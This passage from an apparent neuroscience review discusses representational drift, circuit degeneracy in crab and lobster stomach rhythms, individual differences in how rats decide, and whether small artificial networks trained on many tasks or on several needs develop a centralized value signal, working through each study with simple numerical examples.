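A readout could also adjust its weights as the code moves. Suppose the pattern (3, 1, 0) shifts to (2, 1, 1), so that weights of 1, 1 and 0 now give 3 instead of 4. A common learning rule corrects each weight by

change in weight = learning rate × error × neuron's activity

The error is 1. With a learning rate of 1/6, the weights become about 1.33, 1.17 and 0.17, which brings the output back to 4. After many small corrections, the readout could depend mainly on neurons that were silent at the start.

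Error correction can keep a readout matched to a changing neural code only if something signals the error. During practice, a missing reward could provide that signal. Driscoll and colleagues note that the parietal code changes little from one day to the next, so a readout could lag behind it and still work. But an animal might lose a skill that it didn't practice for a long time. Schoonover and colleagues mention that the brain could avoid this by replaying old patterns offline to keep the readout up to date.

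The neurons that haven't changed could also help correct the readout. Suppose ten neurons normally fire together before a left turn, and two of them suddenly stop. The other eight still indicate a left turn, so the readout can reduce the weights of the two that stopped. This is harder if all ten change slightly, because there are no unchanged neurons to compare them with.

Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that an adaptive readout can take advantage of abrupt jumps in a few cells. They also found that drift in the parietal and visual cortex did not look like a Gaussian random walk, in which change builds up through many small random steps. This makes such a readout more plausible but doesn't show that the brain has one.

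### Stable dynamics beneath changing neurons

The activity of neurons in a population tends to rise and fall together, so a few shared signals can account for much of it. How these signals change over time is called the population's latent dynamics. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, tested whether the dynamics stay the same when the set of recorded neurons changes. Six monkeys moved a handle to targets on a screen, over periods of up to two years. Electrodes recorded about 100 neurons at a time in brain areas that plan movements, carry them out or register the body's position.

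The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so the researchers had to align the recordings before comparing them. Suppose two shared signals have values of 3 and 1. One day, the electrodes pick up two neurons that each follow one signal, so their activity is (3, 1). A year later, they pick up one neuron that follows the sum of the signals and another that follows the difference, so the activity is (4, 2). Adding these two numbers and halving the result gives 3, and halving their difference gives 1, which recovers the original signals. Gallego and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to find the weights that made the signals from two days as similar as possible.

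In one monkey's motor cortex, signals from different days were 93% as similar as signals from the same day when aligned, and 38% as similar without alignment. In one example from the premotor cortex, a classifier identified which of eight targets was correct before the monkey moved. It was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained. On another day, it was right 54% of the time with alignment and 23% without, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

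A method this flexible might make unrelated signals look alike. To test for this, the researchers distorted the real signals in a way no set of weights could undo, and the alignment became significantly worse. The same kind of alignment works between animals, according to *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*.

The result is strong evidence that a description of the population's activity can remain valid when the recorded neurons change. It is weaker evidence about how the brain copes with drift. Much of the change came from electrodes losing some neurons and picking up others, so the neurons themselves may have been stable. If they did drift, the cells that receive their signals would still have needed a way to realign those signals. Gallego and colleagues also caution that dynamics may be less stable in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, where activity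 depends on internal states as well as behavior.

Population structure sometimes persists in the prefrontal cortex. *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* reports that about 60% of neurons were not active on every recording day, yet the population's activity consistently traced a roughly circular path as mice moved between passive and active ways of coping with a threat. In the olfactory cortex, by contrast, the relationships between the patterns for different odors also changed, so two odors that evoked similar patterns one week might evoke dissimilar ones a few weeks later.

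### What can look like drift

Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's behavior. If a mouse runs faster each week, a neuron that responds to speed will seem to change even if its code is fixed. Driscoll and colleagues therefore modeled each neuron's activity using the mouse's running, position and other features of the task. A model that fit a neuron on one day usually failed weeks later, although the mice behaved similarly. Activity also differed much more between distant days than between trials with the most and least similar behavior.

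Arousal is another possible cause, but it usually goes up and down, whereas the changes in the olfactory cortex kept accumulating. Schoonover and colleagues take this as evidence against arousal. Their argument is weaker against a state that changes steadily in one direction, such as growing boredom with the experiment.

An electrode can also slip and begin recording a neighboring cell, which could mislead researchers. To check for this, Schoonover and colleagues compared the shapes of each neuron's electrical spikes over time. The typical correlation between a neuron's spikes on the first and last days was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. Responses to familiar and unfamiliar odors also changed by different amounts, which is even better evidence against this error. Both kinds of response came from the same neurons in the same sessions, so if the researchers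 had lost track of the neurons, both should have changed equally.

In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, neurons' responses to moving stripes stayed stable over several weeks, while their responses to a movie drifted. Eye movements didn't explain the difference. However, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some drift to changes in how animals take in a stimulus, so controlling for eye movements may not remove every effect of behavior.

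Some codes hardly drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) cites bats whose neurons kept very stable place preferences along fixed flight routes, and monkey neurons that stayed selective for faces for months. In songbirds, activity in a brain area that controls song drifts when the bird practices but very little when it performs. The amount of drift researchers find also depends on how they measure activity. In *Temporal coding carries more stable cortical visual representations than firing rate*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) found that the timing of spikes over tens of milliseconds carried a more stable code than firing rate did. Studies that average activity over seconds would miss this code.

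### Why codes drift

One possible cause of drift is synaptic turnover, in which connections between neurons appear, disappear and change strength even without new learning. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* explains that turnover alone should make a code wander at random, whereas drift caused by experience could have a direction that reflects that experience. The effects of experience seem to differ between brain areas. Smelling an odor daily slows drift in the olfactory cortex, while experience appears to make place signals in the hippocampus less stable.

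Continued learning could also cause drift, because storing a new memory can alter the connections that store an old one. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that everyday smells in the cage might gradually overwrite a mouse's responses to the test odors. The evidence from parietal cortex is less clear. When Driscoll and colleagues added new wall patterns, neurons' activity changed more within a session, but drift from day to day did not speed up.

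A third explanation is that the brain has many equally good solutions and nothing keeps it at one of them. With weights of 1, 1 and 0, the patterns (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 5) both produce the correct output of 4. A learning process that corrects only output errors will not push the second pattern back toward the first, so noise can move the code from one to the other. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a proposal of this kind by Qin and colleagues. It also describes one by Ratzon and colleagues in which the code slowly moves toward solutions with fewer active neurons, such as (4, 0, 0) in the example. This second kind of drift would have a direction even if the animal experienced nothing new.

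Drift may not require the connections between neurons to change. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* presents a model in which neurons' preferences drift when only their excitability, or how easily they fire, varies at random. Several of these processes could operate at once, and recordings of activity alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

### Finding a goal in a moving code

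Suppose a researcher finds 50 parietal neurons that signal a coming left turn. A month later, many of them will no longer signal it. Silencing those 50 might then have little effect on left turns, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the area doesn't matter. A decoder trained on the original neurons could fail for the same reason, although a new decoder would work on activity from the same area.

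A description of the population's structure can stay valid for longer. If the activity patterns for four conditions form a square, they may still form a square after every neuron has changed its role. But a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a researcher can't tell from the shape alone which corner stands for which condition. To label the corners again, the researcher needs some trials where the condition is known, as Gallego and colleagues needed movements to known targets.

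Neither drift nor stability in the neural code is evidence about whether an objective is centralized. One area could hold the animal's goal, with no substitute elsewhere, while the neurons carrying it changed from week to week. Many areas could also each hold a stable copy. The 40-week recordings suggest that a list of the neurons that encode value in a mouse's OFC could remain useful for much of the animal's life, at least if the juices on offer stay the same.

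## Different circuits that do the same job

A neural code can change within one animal while its behavior stays the same. Two animals that behave alike can also have different circuits. Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that structurally different parts can perform the same function.

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished degeneracy from redundancy in 2001. A redundant system has several copies of the same part, like an airplane with two identical navigation computers. A degenerate system has different parts that can do the same job. The classic example, according to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, is the genetic code, in which different DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid. Because the parts differ, they may stop being interchangeable when conditions change. For example, a paper map can replace a navigation computer by day, but not in a dark cockpit.

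Within one brain, redundancy and degeneracy both provide substitutes, so a representation with either kind of backup fails the fourth test for a centralized objective. Degeneracy between individuals raises a different problem, because each animal might depend on a single mechanism that differs from animal to animal.

### Twenty million versions of a stomach rhythm

The best-studied example is a circuit of about ten neurons that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. A group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst of spikes, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY, and the cycle repeats. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition wears off. LP normally rebounds sooner than PY.

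Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the properties of such a circuit. They built a computer model with one cell for each group and seven synapses. Four of the synapses could have five strengths each, from nothing to strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. The three synapses onto PY could have six. The researchers also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of ion channels. They simulated every combination:

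number of circuits = 5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

They first looked for circuits whose neurons burst in the right order. The pacemaker had to stop before LP started, and LP had to start and stop before PY did. They then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. For example, a full cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

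| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Right order of bursts | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features in the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of the three cells could produce a normal rhythm with suitable synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength the researchers tried. They tried strengths of up to 100 nanosiemens for the seventh, from LP to PY, but it was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and never above 30. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

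The circuits still varied widely under stricter requirements. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others within 10% of each one on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and most synapses in each set varied in strength over the whole range.

However, nearly 98% of the combinations failed. Circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their cells differed. A synapse can have almost any strength, provided the rest of the circuit suits it.

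The 2.2% figure depends on which strengths and cells the researchers simulated. Real circuits also have to keep working as hormones and other chemicals alter them, which could rule out some of the successful combinations. But the broad result has held up in another kind of model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used simulated evolution to produce circuits with closely matching stomach rhythms, and 7 of their 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

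### How much real animals differ

A model can show which circuits would work, but not which ones animals have. For this reason, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned in *Models wagging the dog* whether real circuits vary as widely as the successful models. They drew on their own experiments and simulations.

Measurements do show large differences between animals. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs. A conductance measures how easily current flows through a cell's ion channels. For each conductance, the highest value was 2.9 to 4 times the lowest.

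Measurement error can't explain all of this spread. Each crab has two pacemaker neurons of a type called PD. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes measurements of how actively these neurons used the gene for one ion channel. Activity differed three- to fourfold between crabs but was closely matched in the two PD neurons of any one crab. If the differences were only error, two neurons from the same crab would differ as much as neurons from different crabs.

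Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) looked for signs that some differences compensate for others. Across 69 crabs, the rhythm's cycle lasted anywhere from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each neuron fired at a similar point in the cycle. In 22 crabs, they also measured the inhibition that LP receives from two types of pacemaker neuron. It averaged 97 units from one type and 57 from the other, with standard deviations of 32 and 23. If the two varied independently, their total would have a standard deviation of

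√(32² + 23²) ≈ 39

The actual figure was 29, because crabs with more of one kind of inhibition tended to have less of the other. Some of this pattern could come from the method. The researchers estimated both amounts by splitting one measured current, so an error that raised one estimate would lower the other.

Some of the differences between the crabs' circuits showed up in their rhythms, though the rhythms were still similar enough to do the job. The more inhibition LP received from the PD neurons, the later in the cycle it fired (correlation 0.77).

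### Heat and other stresses

Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can behave differently under stress. Warming is a good test because each type of ion channel responds to it differently. In *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature*, researchers blocked one current in the stomach circuits of crabs and then changed the temperature. The rhythm no longer sped up reliably as the temperature rose, and the effect of the block varied substantially from crab to crab. The paper suggests that some crabs have combinations of currents that depend more heavily on the blocked one.

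If a circuit gets hot enough, its rhythm breaks down in a pattern that varies between individuals. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which this pattern varied less among crabs that had adjusted to extreme temperatures in the laboratory than among crabs kept in a more typical range. One possible explanation is that fewer combinations of circuit properties work at extreme temperatures, so the crabs' circuits became more alike.

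Changing different parts of a circuit can also have different effects. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but different parameters. The circuits tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the cells' own conductances.

Whether a circuit still does the same job can depend on where researchers measure its output. In *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system*, Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues (2026) recorded from crabs' nerves and stomach muscles together. The rhythm in the nerves persisted during warming, but the muscles contracted less. Someone who recorded only the nerves would have concluded that the system had fully compensated for the change in temperature.

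### Why the average can mislead

Researchers often deal with differences between animals by averaging measurements across them. Suppose a circuit works only if two of its properties multiply to 16. One animal has values of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. Both circuits work, but the averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25. These averages describe a circuit that neither animal has and that wouldn't work.

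Golowasch and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic model of a neuron. They made 2,000 versions with random values for five conductances, and 164 of them fired exactly one spike in each burst. A version with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 400 | 20 | 1 |
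| Example B | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, the neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough of this potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. Neurons short of either one fire only one spike, so on a graph of the two conductances they form an L shape, with one arm along each axis. Their average falls between the arms, where neurons have enough of both to fire again.

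Even when the researchers built 500 more neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, taking account of how the conductances varied together, only 28% fired one spike per burst. To see the L, researchers have to measure both conductances in the same cell. Measuring each in a separate group of cells would show that both tend to be low, but not that a cell can have a high value of one if it has a low value of the other.

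Averaging sometimes works. In the same model, averaging the neurons that fired two spikes per burst gave a neuron that also fired two, and the same held for larger numbers of spikes. The method works when the average falls inside the range of working combinations, but researchers can't tell from the average alone whether it does.

### Rats that solve one task in different ways

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, looked for similar differences in how rats make decisions, a much more complex process than a stomach rhythm. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of short tones, each from the left or right and either high or low. A cue indicated which of two rules to follow. Under the location rule, the rat had to turn toward the side with more tones. Under the frequency rule, it had to turn right if more tones were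 high and left if more were low. The same sounds could therefore require opposite turns, depending on the rule.

Activity in the rats' frontal cortex moved along a line as they decided, toward one end for a right turn and the other for a left turn. A tone could push activity along this line, off to the side, or both. Connections within the circuit then brought the activity back to the line, and this return could also carry it toward one end. In a simplified version with one sideways direction, the lasting effect of a tone is

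effect = push along the line + w × sideways push

where w depends on the connections. A tone from the right should move the rat toward a right turn when location matters, and have no effect when only frequency does. The table shows three ways to make that difference.

| Situation | Push along the line | Sideways push | w | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location doesn't matter | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
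| Location matters: change the direct push | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Location matters: change the sideways push | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Location matters: change the circuit's dynamics | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All three changes have the same lasting effect, and a brain can combine them in any proportion, but they differ in speed. Changing the direct push makes the tone immediately move activity 2 units along the line instead of 1. With the other two changes, the tone still moves activity 1 unit at first, and the difference appears only as the activity settles.

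Pagan and colleagues measured this speed in seven rats. It varied widely between rats, even though they all performed well. It also varied within individual rats, so a rat's speed for location didn't predict its speed for frequency.

Some of this variation could be noise, especially as the researchers recorded more than 2,000 neurons in one rat and only 54 in another. But they also predicted that if a rat's brain needs time to treat relevant and irrelevant tones differently, it will have too little time to do so for tones just before the decision, so those tones should influence the rat's choice by similar amounts under both rules. The rats' behavior matched their neural activity as predicted, with a correlation of −0.73 between the two measures. (The theory predicts a negative correlation because of how the researchers defined the measures.) The neural measure came from tones in the first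 half of each trial and the behavioral measure from tones in the second half, so noise in the recordings is unlikely to explain the correlation.

The experiment couldn't separate a change in the sideways push from a change in the circuit's dynamics. This matters for where the brain applies the rule, because a change in either kind of push could happen in sensory areas, before the signal reaches the frontal cortex, while a change in dynamics has to happen within the decision circuit. The results are good evidence that different rats use different computations, but they don't yet show that the rule acts in different places in different rats.

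Pagan and colleagues also built artificial networks that used each solution. A standard analysis, which averages activity over many similar trials, gave similar results for all of these networks and for the rats. When the researchers trained networks in the usual way instead of designing them, most relied on a change in dynamics. So a trained network may reproduce an animal's behavior and average activity but use a different mechanism.

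### Robustness and distorted values

The same difficulty affects the debate over value in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). In *Irrational decisions reflect robustness constraints on value computations implemented by orbitofrontal circuits*, Bénon, Pessiglione and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from two monkeys that chose between two gambles for juice. Each gamble had a probability and an amount, and the monkeys saw these four pieces of information one at a time.

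The researchers trained artificial networks to evaluate the gambles correctly. They trained 1,000 networks of each of ten designs. Half the designs calculated a value for each gamble, while the others calculated only the difference between the two. The designs also varied in how they labeled the gambles, for example as left and right or as first and second. All the trained networks made the same choices, but their internal activity differed.

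Training made two designs more similar to the OFC on both of the researchers' measures. One calculated a value for each gamble, and the other calculated only the difference. Even together, recordings from 189 OFC neurons and the monkeys' choices couldn't show which design was closer to what the monkeys' brains do, so it remained unclear whether the OFC holds the value of each option.

On about 20% of trials, the monkeys chose the gamble with the lower expected reward. Bénon and colleagues adjusted the connections in their networks to reproduce the monkeys' actual choices, including these apparent mistakes. In the adjusted networks, early information left a trace that later information didn't fully override, so the value the networks assigned to a gamble depended on the order in which its details appeared. Networks fitted to one monkey also predicted the other's choices better than the original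 networks did, which suggests that the two monkeys shared some of these distortions.

The adjusted networks used about as much energy as the originals and transmitted less information. Their only advantage was coping better with noise and damage. When the researchers removed between 10% and 50% of the units that combine information, the adjusted networks kept making good choices more often than the originals. Bénon and colleagues suggest that evolution favored OFC circuits that can survive damage, and that distorted values are a side effect.

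The evidence for this idea is indirect. The experiment shows that networks with monkey-like mistakes are sturdier, but it doesn't show that a need for sturdiness caused the mistakes in monkeys. Each network had only ten units for combining information, so removing 10% meant removing one unit. A real OFC might respond differently to damage. Some of the "mistakes" may also be preferences, since a monkey that likes risk could reasonably choose a gamble with a lower average reward.

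If the idea is right, it counts against a tidy central store of value in two ways. Values would depend on the order of events as well as on the options, so they would be less consistent across contexts. And if a circuit keeps working after losing some of its units, those units have partial substitutes, although the circuit as a whole could still be the only one that does the job.

### Looking for an objective in more than one brain

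When individuals differ, averaging can make a centralized mechanism look distributed. Suppose half the animals in a study use area A to make choices and the other half use area B. Each animal gets 90% of trials right, or 50% if researchers silence the area it uses. Silencing A lowers the group's average to 70%, and so does silencing B. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that every animal spreads the job across both areas, when each depends on just one.

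Researchers could see this in the individual results, because silencing A would badly impair some animals and leave the others unaffected. But many experiments include only a few animals. With three or four monkeys per group, as in Capkova and colleagues' lesion data, such a split would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

A mechanism found in one animal may therefore be absent in the next. If a decoder trained on one animal fails on another, the two brains could still use the same mechanism with different neurons. Methods that align activity between animals can show that it follows similar paths, but this doesn't prove that the animals share a mechanism, because Pagan and colleagues' artificial networks produced similar average activity through different mechanisms.

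Researchers can learn more by testing animals in conditions where the candidate mechanisms predict different behavior, just as heating crabs reveals differences between their circuits. For example, a mouse that compares values and a mouse that follows a learned policy might press the same lever for months. If both then got sick after eating that lever's food elsewhere, the mouse that compares values should press less as soon as it returned to the lever, while the other should keep pressing until new experience there changed its policy.

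## Whether small artificial networks centralize when trained on many tasks

Researchers can record and alter only some of the neurons behind an animal's behavior, but in an artificial network they can record every unit (a simplified neuron), change any connection and run the same trial again. They also know exactly what they trained the network to do.

Many neuroscientists therefore train recurrent networks on tasks they would normally give to monkeys. The units in a recurrent network send signals to one another as well as to the output, so activity can outlast a stimulus, which memory requires. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* reports that networks trained on five standard laboratory tasks developed many, though not all, of the features seen in recorded neurons. This resemblance doesn't prove that the brain uses the same mechanism, as Pagan and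 colleagues' networks showed, but it suggests mechanisms to look for.

### The objective outside the network

A training objective is a score that a training program tries to improve by adjusting the network's connections. Suppose a network has a single connection with weight w, so an input of x produces an output of wx. To teach it to double numbers, the program adjusts w to reduce

loss = (wx − 2x)²

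Training ends with w at 2, so the network now doubles any number. The training program computed the loss, and nothing inside the network measures it.

A larger network might develop an internal estimate of how well it is doing, or of how much reward to expect, if that helped it produce the right outputs. Researchers have to look for such an estimate inside the network, as they would in a brain, because a network trained on a single score doesn't necessarily contain one.

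### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks. Some tasks required responding toward a stimulus, some required responding away from it, and others involved comparing two stimuli, matching them or remembering one through a delay. Each task had its own input line, which was active whenever the network had to do that task.

The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied from one stimulus to another within each task. In one network, the units formed about 15 clusters, each active in a different set of tasks. Silencing one cluster mainly disrupted the tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Another cluster took part both in comparing stimuli across a delay and in simpler decisions without a delay. The units were grouped by the processes that tasks shared, rather than by individual task.

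The network could also combine some of these processes when the researchers combined its task inputs. They turned on the input lines for "respond away" and "respond after a delay", and set the line for "respond" to a negative value. The network then responded away from the stimulus after a delay, although it normally did that task only when a different line was active. This method failed for the matching tasks.

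In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined what the shared parts do. They trained similar networks on up to 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that don't change while the input is constant. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and respond toward it, and in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. Both tasks used the same ring of fixed points, and each position on the ring stored one direction.

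The ring stored the direction of the upcoming response, not the direction of the stimulus. A stimulus at 90 degrees in the "opposite" task therefore sent activity to about the same place as a stimulus at 270 degrees in the other task. The rule affected where the activity went while the stimulus was present. After that, the memory worked the same way in both tasks.

The researchers gradually changed the input from one task's rule signal to the other's to check that the tasks shared one ring rather than using two similar ones. The ring persisted at every step. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared such parts, although the researchers had suspected that networks share them because they have few units to spare.

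### Shared codes and separate modules

Training on several tasks can also produce the abstract format described earlier, in which a decoder trained on some conditions works on others. Suppose a network sees berries that differ in size and sweetness. If its only task depends on size plus sweetness, it can keep just that sum, and then no decoder can recover the size. If a second task depends on size minus sweetness, the network has to keep both quantities, and adding them gives twice the berry's size. A decoder trained to read size from sweet berries would then also work on sour ones.

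Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that their networks reliably developed abstract codes, even when most of the tasks were not closely related to the underlying variables. This held whether the networks learned from correct answers or from rewards. The codes also helped the networks learn new tasks from a few examples. By contrast, Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys, which practiced a single rule, gradually lost information about color and shape.

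Whether the units also divide into separate modules depends on the tasks and the network's design. Johnston and Fusi report in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* that modules appear when the context changes what a network has to do. Yang and colleagues compared 256 designs and found that how a unit turns its input into activity mattered most. When activity could not fall below zero and had no upper limit, over 80% of networks formed more than five clusters. When activity leveled off at high inputs, about 80% formed only two, the minimum the method allowed. Driscoll and colleagues also found clusters when they kept activity positive, but the reused fixed points appeared in every design they tried.

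The order of training also affects how much tasks share units. Most of these networks practiced all their tasks in random order. When Yang and colleagues taught tasks one after another, while protecting the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks, more units took part in several tasks. This was closer to their recordings from the monkey frontal eye field. *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* describes a different learning rule, which moves a new task's activity into separate directions if it would interfere with older tasks but lets the network reuse old parts where it can.

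A network can have a code that is shared across contexts with or without having modules. If one unit carries a berry's size and another its sweetness, each unit is a module. If the units instead carry the sum and difference of size and sweetness, neither is a module, but a decoder can still read the size of every berry. Looking for clusters of units is therefore of little use in finding out whether a representation is shared across contexts.

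### A network that chooses between goods

Yang and Driscoll's networks learned from examples of correct responses, so they had no rewards to compare. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained networks of 256 units to choose between goods like the juices in the monkey experiments. To make the networks more realistic, each unit either excited all the units it connected to or inhibited them all. There were five goods, from A (the most valuable) to E, and five tasks.

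| Task | Choice | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | C or E, in different amounts | Comparing values |
| Risky | C or E, with different amounts and probabilities | Combining amount with probability |
| Bundles | B and C together, or D and E together | Adding values |
| Ternary | A, C or E | A third option |
| Sequential | C and E, shown one after the other | Remembering the first offer |

The network received the amount and probability of each good as numbers, but had to learn from rewards what a unit of each good was worth. If C was worth twice as much as E, three units of C earned 6 points and three units of E earned 3. Like the actor-critic learners described earlier, the network had two readouts, an actor and a critic, and both drew on the same network units.

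The researchers trained 20 networks on all five tasks until each picked the most valuable offer on at least 90% of completed trials. The exchange rates they inferred from the networks' choices closely matched the ones used in training. Many units resembled the offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells of the monkey orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). Most units had mixed selectivity, but the most strongly tuned ones tended to follow a single variable.

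### Where the network computes value

To find out where the values came from, Battista and colleagues removed the connections between the units and left only those from the inputs. The networks could no longer choose, but their activity still represented the values of the offers. The input connections were therefore enough to compute the values, but comparing them required the connections between units.

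In another test, they trained 50 networks on the risky task and made C worth between one and five times as much as E. Networks that valued C more had stronger input connections for the amount of C, and the average strength of these connections accounted for 84% of the variation in that value. The exchange rate was therefore stored in the input connections, so a network could in principle learn the value of a new good without changing the circuit that compares offers.

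The value of a risky offer also depends on multiplying its amount by its probability, although units only add up their inputs. A threshold helps to solve this problem. Suppose amount and probability each run from 0 to 1, and a unit's activity is

activity = amount + probability − 1, or 0 if that is negative

If both inputs are 1, the unit's activity is 1, and if either is 0, its activity is 0, as in multiplication. Between these extremes the unit is less accurate. For example, inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 instead of 0.25. A weighted sum of many units with different thresholds can come much closer. In the networks without connections between units, activity matched the product of amount and probability better than their sum.

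The researchers also trained ten networks on a limited set of risky offers. Either both probabilities were 0.5 and the amounts varied, or both goods came in half their maximum amounts and the probabilities varied. The networks still chose well when amounts and probabilities varied together. Battista and colleagues call this "conclusive evidence" that the networks multiply amount by probability, arguing that a network that added them would fail.

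If each amount is scaled so that the good's maximum is 1, a network that added amount and probability instead of multiplying them would choose correctly on every training trial and on more than 90% of random new ones. It would choose wrongly between, for example, an amount of 0.9 with a probability of 0.2 and an amount of 0.5 with a probability of 0.5, because the first option has the larger sum (1.1 against 1) but the smaller product (0.18 against 0.25). The networks' activity is therefore better evidence that they multiply than their choices are.

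### How the network compares values

Once the offers have values, the units that favor each option compete, which turns a small difference in value into a clear choice. Units that favor C excite inhibitory units that suppress the units that favor E, and vice versa. Suppose the C group receives an input of 6, the E group receives an input of 4, and each group's input is reduced by 1.2 times the other group's activity. The C group settles at 6 and the E group at 0, because 4 − 1.2 × 6 is negative.

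This inhibition also explains why some units fired less as value rose, even though all the inputs were excitatory. Silencing those units made choices less accurate in all five tasks. The monkey OFC also has neurons of this kind, so the model predicts that silencing them would impair a monkey's choices.

### What the choice tasks share

The same pattern of inhibition appeared in all five tasks. To see whether the tasks also used the same units, the researchers grouped units by how much their activity varied in each task. One cluster was active in every task, another mainly in the ternary task, and a third almost only in the sequential task. They then silenced each cluster in turn in one network. Silencing the shared cluster severely impaired performance on all five tasks, while silencing either specialized cluster mostly impaired performance on its own task.

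Networks trained on one task could sometimes do others. Networks trained on the ternary task could immediately do the standard and risky tasks, but those trained only on the standard task failed at the sequential task, which requires memory. Training on the standard task first helped networks learn the ternary, bundles and sequential tasks faster, and further training on the risky task sped up learning even more.

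By the four tests, value in these networks is closer to centralized than anything described so far in a brain. Researchers could read it out, the networks represented it similarly across most tasks, and silencing the units that all the tasks shared severely impaired performance. But Battista and colleagues built a single population of units that had to do everything, so no other region could have taken over from the silenced units. They note this limit and suggest adding regions. The critic's readout is less central because it predicts reward but doesn't feed back into the network, so deleting it after training would not change the network's choices.

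The common scale also came from the training, because the researchers set the exchange rates between goods and rewarded the networks with a single number. A network had to learn those rates to score well. The experiment shows how a circuit can store and use a common scale, but it doesn't show that one would develop without a single reward. The networks also had no input for hunger or thirst, so unlike a monkey that has eaten its fill, they would keep valuing C at the same rate until further training changed their connections.

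### One learner or one for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested simulated agents that had several needs instead of a single reward. The agents moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. An agent had an internal level for each resource that fell steadily, and it had to keep all four levels near a target of 5.

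One kind of agent had a single network, which learned from a combined reward. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, each move earned the amount by which it reduced the agent's overall need:

need = √(sum of each shortage to the fourth power)

The other kind had four networks, each rewarded only for reducing one need. To choose a move, the agent added up the values that the four networks gave each possible move. Both kinds had about 1.09 million adjustable connections, and every network received all four levels as input.

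The combined reward for a drink depends on hunger. Suppose an agent is short of 4 units of water and a drink reduces the shortage to 3. If it lacks nothing else, the reward is 16 − 9 = 7. If it is also short of 3 units of food, the reward is only about 5.6. A separate learner for water gets 7 in both cases.

The agents with separate learners needed much less random exploration. Agents like these usually start by moving at random and gradually rely more on what they have learned. The combined agents did better the longer this random period lasted. The agents with separate learners did at least as well as the best combined agents when only 1% of their moves were random from the start.

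Disagreement between the learners may explain this. Suppose the food learner gives moving left a value of 6 and moving right a value of 2, while the water learner gives them 1 and 4. Left has the higher total, 7 to 6, so the water learner gets data about a place it would not have chosen to visit.

Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, which the agents had never experienced. The separate learners kept the other three levels steady, while the combined agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

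The formula for the combined reward could account for much of this failure. Normally, cutting a shortage from 2 to 1 earns 3 points if the other levels are on target. With one level stuck 15 above its target, the same improvement earns

√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

so the reward for looking after the other needs almost vanishes. A combined agent rewarded with the simple sum of the four separate rewards would still have earned 3 points, and might have coped better. The result is good evidence against this way of combining needs, but weaker evidence against having a single learner.

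The team's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested the idea in more environments. Agents with separate learners again explored without being made to, and they coped better when the environment changed. They also controlled their internal levels better as the number of conflicting needs grew.

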